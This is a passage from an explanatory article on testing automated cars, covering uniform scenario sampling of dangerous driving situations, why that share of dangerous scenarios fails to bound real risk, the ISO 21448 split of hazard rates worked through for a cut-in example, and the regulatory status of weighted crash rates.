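Establishing the same allowance for ordinary cut-ins would take about 10 million paired tests. Importance sampling cannot reduce this number much, for the same reason that it cannot rule out hidden failures with few tests. A formal proof that the real car handles ordinary cut-ins safely would make these tests unnecessary, but it would have to cover the real brakes and sensors as well as the simulated ones.

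### Evaluation without scenario probabilities

Zhou and colleagues avoid the traffic model altogether. They define a bounded range for each variable, such as gaps from 5 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second, and measure the share of this space in which the car gets into danger. If D is the set of dangerous scenarios and S the set of all scenarios in the bounded range, the result is

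volume of D / volume of S.

To estimate it, the program draws scenarios from S and counts the dangerous ones. This is plain sampling from a uniform distribution instead of the nominal one.

A scenario counts as dangerous if the time to collision falls to a chosen limit. In a car-following test with a limit of one second, the dangerous share rose from 3.6% for scenarios lasting 0.2 seconds to 17.2% for those lasting five seconds. These shares are large enough that rarity is no longer a problem. Simulating a million scenarios took less than a minute, and for the shortest scenarios the estimates agreed with an exact calculation to within about 1%.

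The method needs no traffic recordings, so it can compare cars in places or situations for which nobody has reliable data. Zhou and colleagues used it to rank the six production cars. The fitted model of the best-ranked car had the shortest target time gap but reacted most strongly to differences in speed.

The drawback is that the result is not directly connected to the residual risk. Extending the maximum gap from 100 to 200 metres would probably lower the share of dangerous scenarios, but the car would be no safer. Zhou and colleagues warn against comparing their figure with crash rates and note that it includes many scenarios in which no car could avoid the danger.

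They argue that the method and a probability-based test will nevertheless rank highly automated cars in roughly the same order. Their theorem requires that the scenarios in which only one of the two cars fails all have similar probabilities, which need not hold even for very safe cars. Suppose car A fails in 1% of the scenario space, and those failure scenarios have a total probability of 10⁻⁹ in real traffic. Car B fails in only 0.1% of the space, but its failure scenarios have a total probability of 10⁻⁶. Measured by volume, B would look ten times safer than A even though it fails 1,000 times as often on the road.

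Sampling evenly also produces strange driving. In the five-second test, the lead car's acceleration can change 25 times and lies between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. If each value is an independent, even draw, the chance that the car brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared throughout is

(1/6)²⁵ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰.

Sustained hard braking, one of the most obvious dangers on a motorway, therefore has almost no effect on the score.

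To turn the volume into a bound on the risk, the engineers need some information about traffic. If they could show that no scenario is more than M times as probable on the road as under even sampling, the risk would be at most M times the dangerous share. With M = 1,000 and a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the dangerous share would have to be below 10⁻⁹. With failures that rare, the engineers would again need an efficient way to sample them.

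### Standards and regulators

As Betschinske and colleagues explain, a manufacturer following the safety standard ISO 21448 sets a limit on harm, chooses its own test methods and justifies why they are suitable. The methods have to cover known and unknown dangerous scenarios. For the unknown ones, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period, among other methods.

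An annex to the standard contains a calculation that closely resembles a simple weighted test. It splits the rate of a hazardous behaviour into two factors:

rate of hazard = rate of triggering situations × probability of the hazard in such a situation.

The manufacturer may estimate the two factors separately, each with its own error allowance, and these add up to the total allowance.

For the cut-in example, the traffic recordings give the first factor and the tests give the second. Each has an allowance of 2.5%, and the engineers have proved ordinary cut-ins safe. With 17 hard cut-ins among 173,692 recorded ones, the upper limit on their share is 1.57 × 10⁻⁴. With 200 failures in 20,000 tests of hard cut-ins, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.0115. The risk is therefore at most

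1.57 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.0115 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁶,

at 95% confidence. With the share of hard cut-ins known exactly, the limit was 1.12 × 10⁻⁶, so most of the increase comes from the small number of recordings. The calculation still takes the relative frequencies within the hard class from the traffic model.

This gives manufacturers a basis in an existing standard for weighting test results by how often a class of scenarios occurs. A weight that multiplies the probabilities of hundreds of modelled decisions is much harder to justify, because nobody can check each probability against recordings. Betschinske and colleagues consider simulated fleet testing unready for use in a quantitative safety argument. They also give it their lowest rating for compatibility with black-box systems, whose internal software the tester cannot access. Even the Michigan crash-rate test, described as a black-box method, needed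 Autoware's internal data to bypass its detection software.

ISO/TS 5083, a draft technical specification for automated driving, also continues to rely on road tests. It suggests that cars which drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much real-world test driving as today's driver-assistance systems.

Whether any regulator has accepted a weighted crash rate as part of a manufacturer's wider safety case remains an open question. Liu and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no systematic testing programme for self-driving cars, particularly one run by independent testers. Established programmes such as the New Car Assessment Program, which awards safety ratings, use fixed scenarios and do not estimate a crash rate. The US Department of Transportation helped to fund the Michigan programme, but the 2025 paper states that its findings do not necessarily reflect government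 policy.
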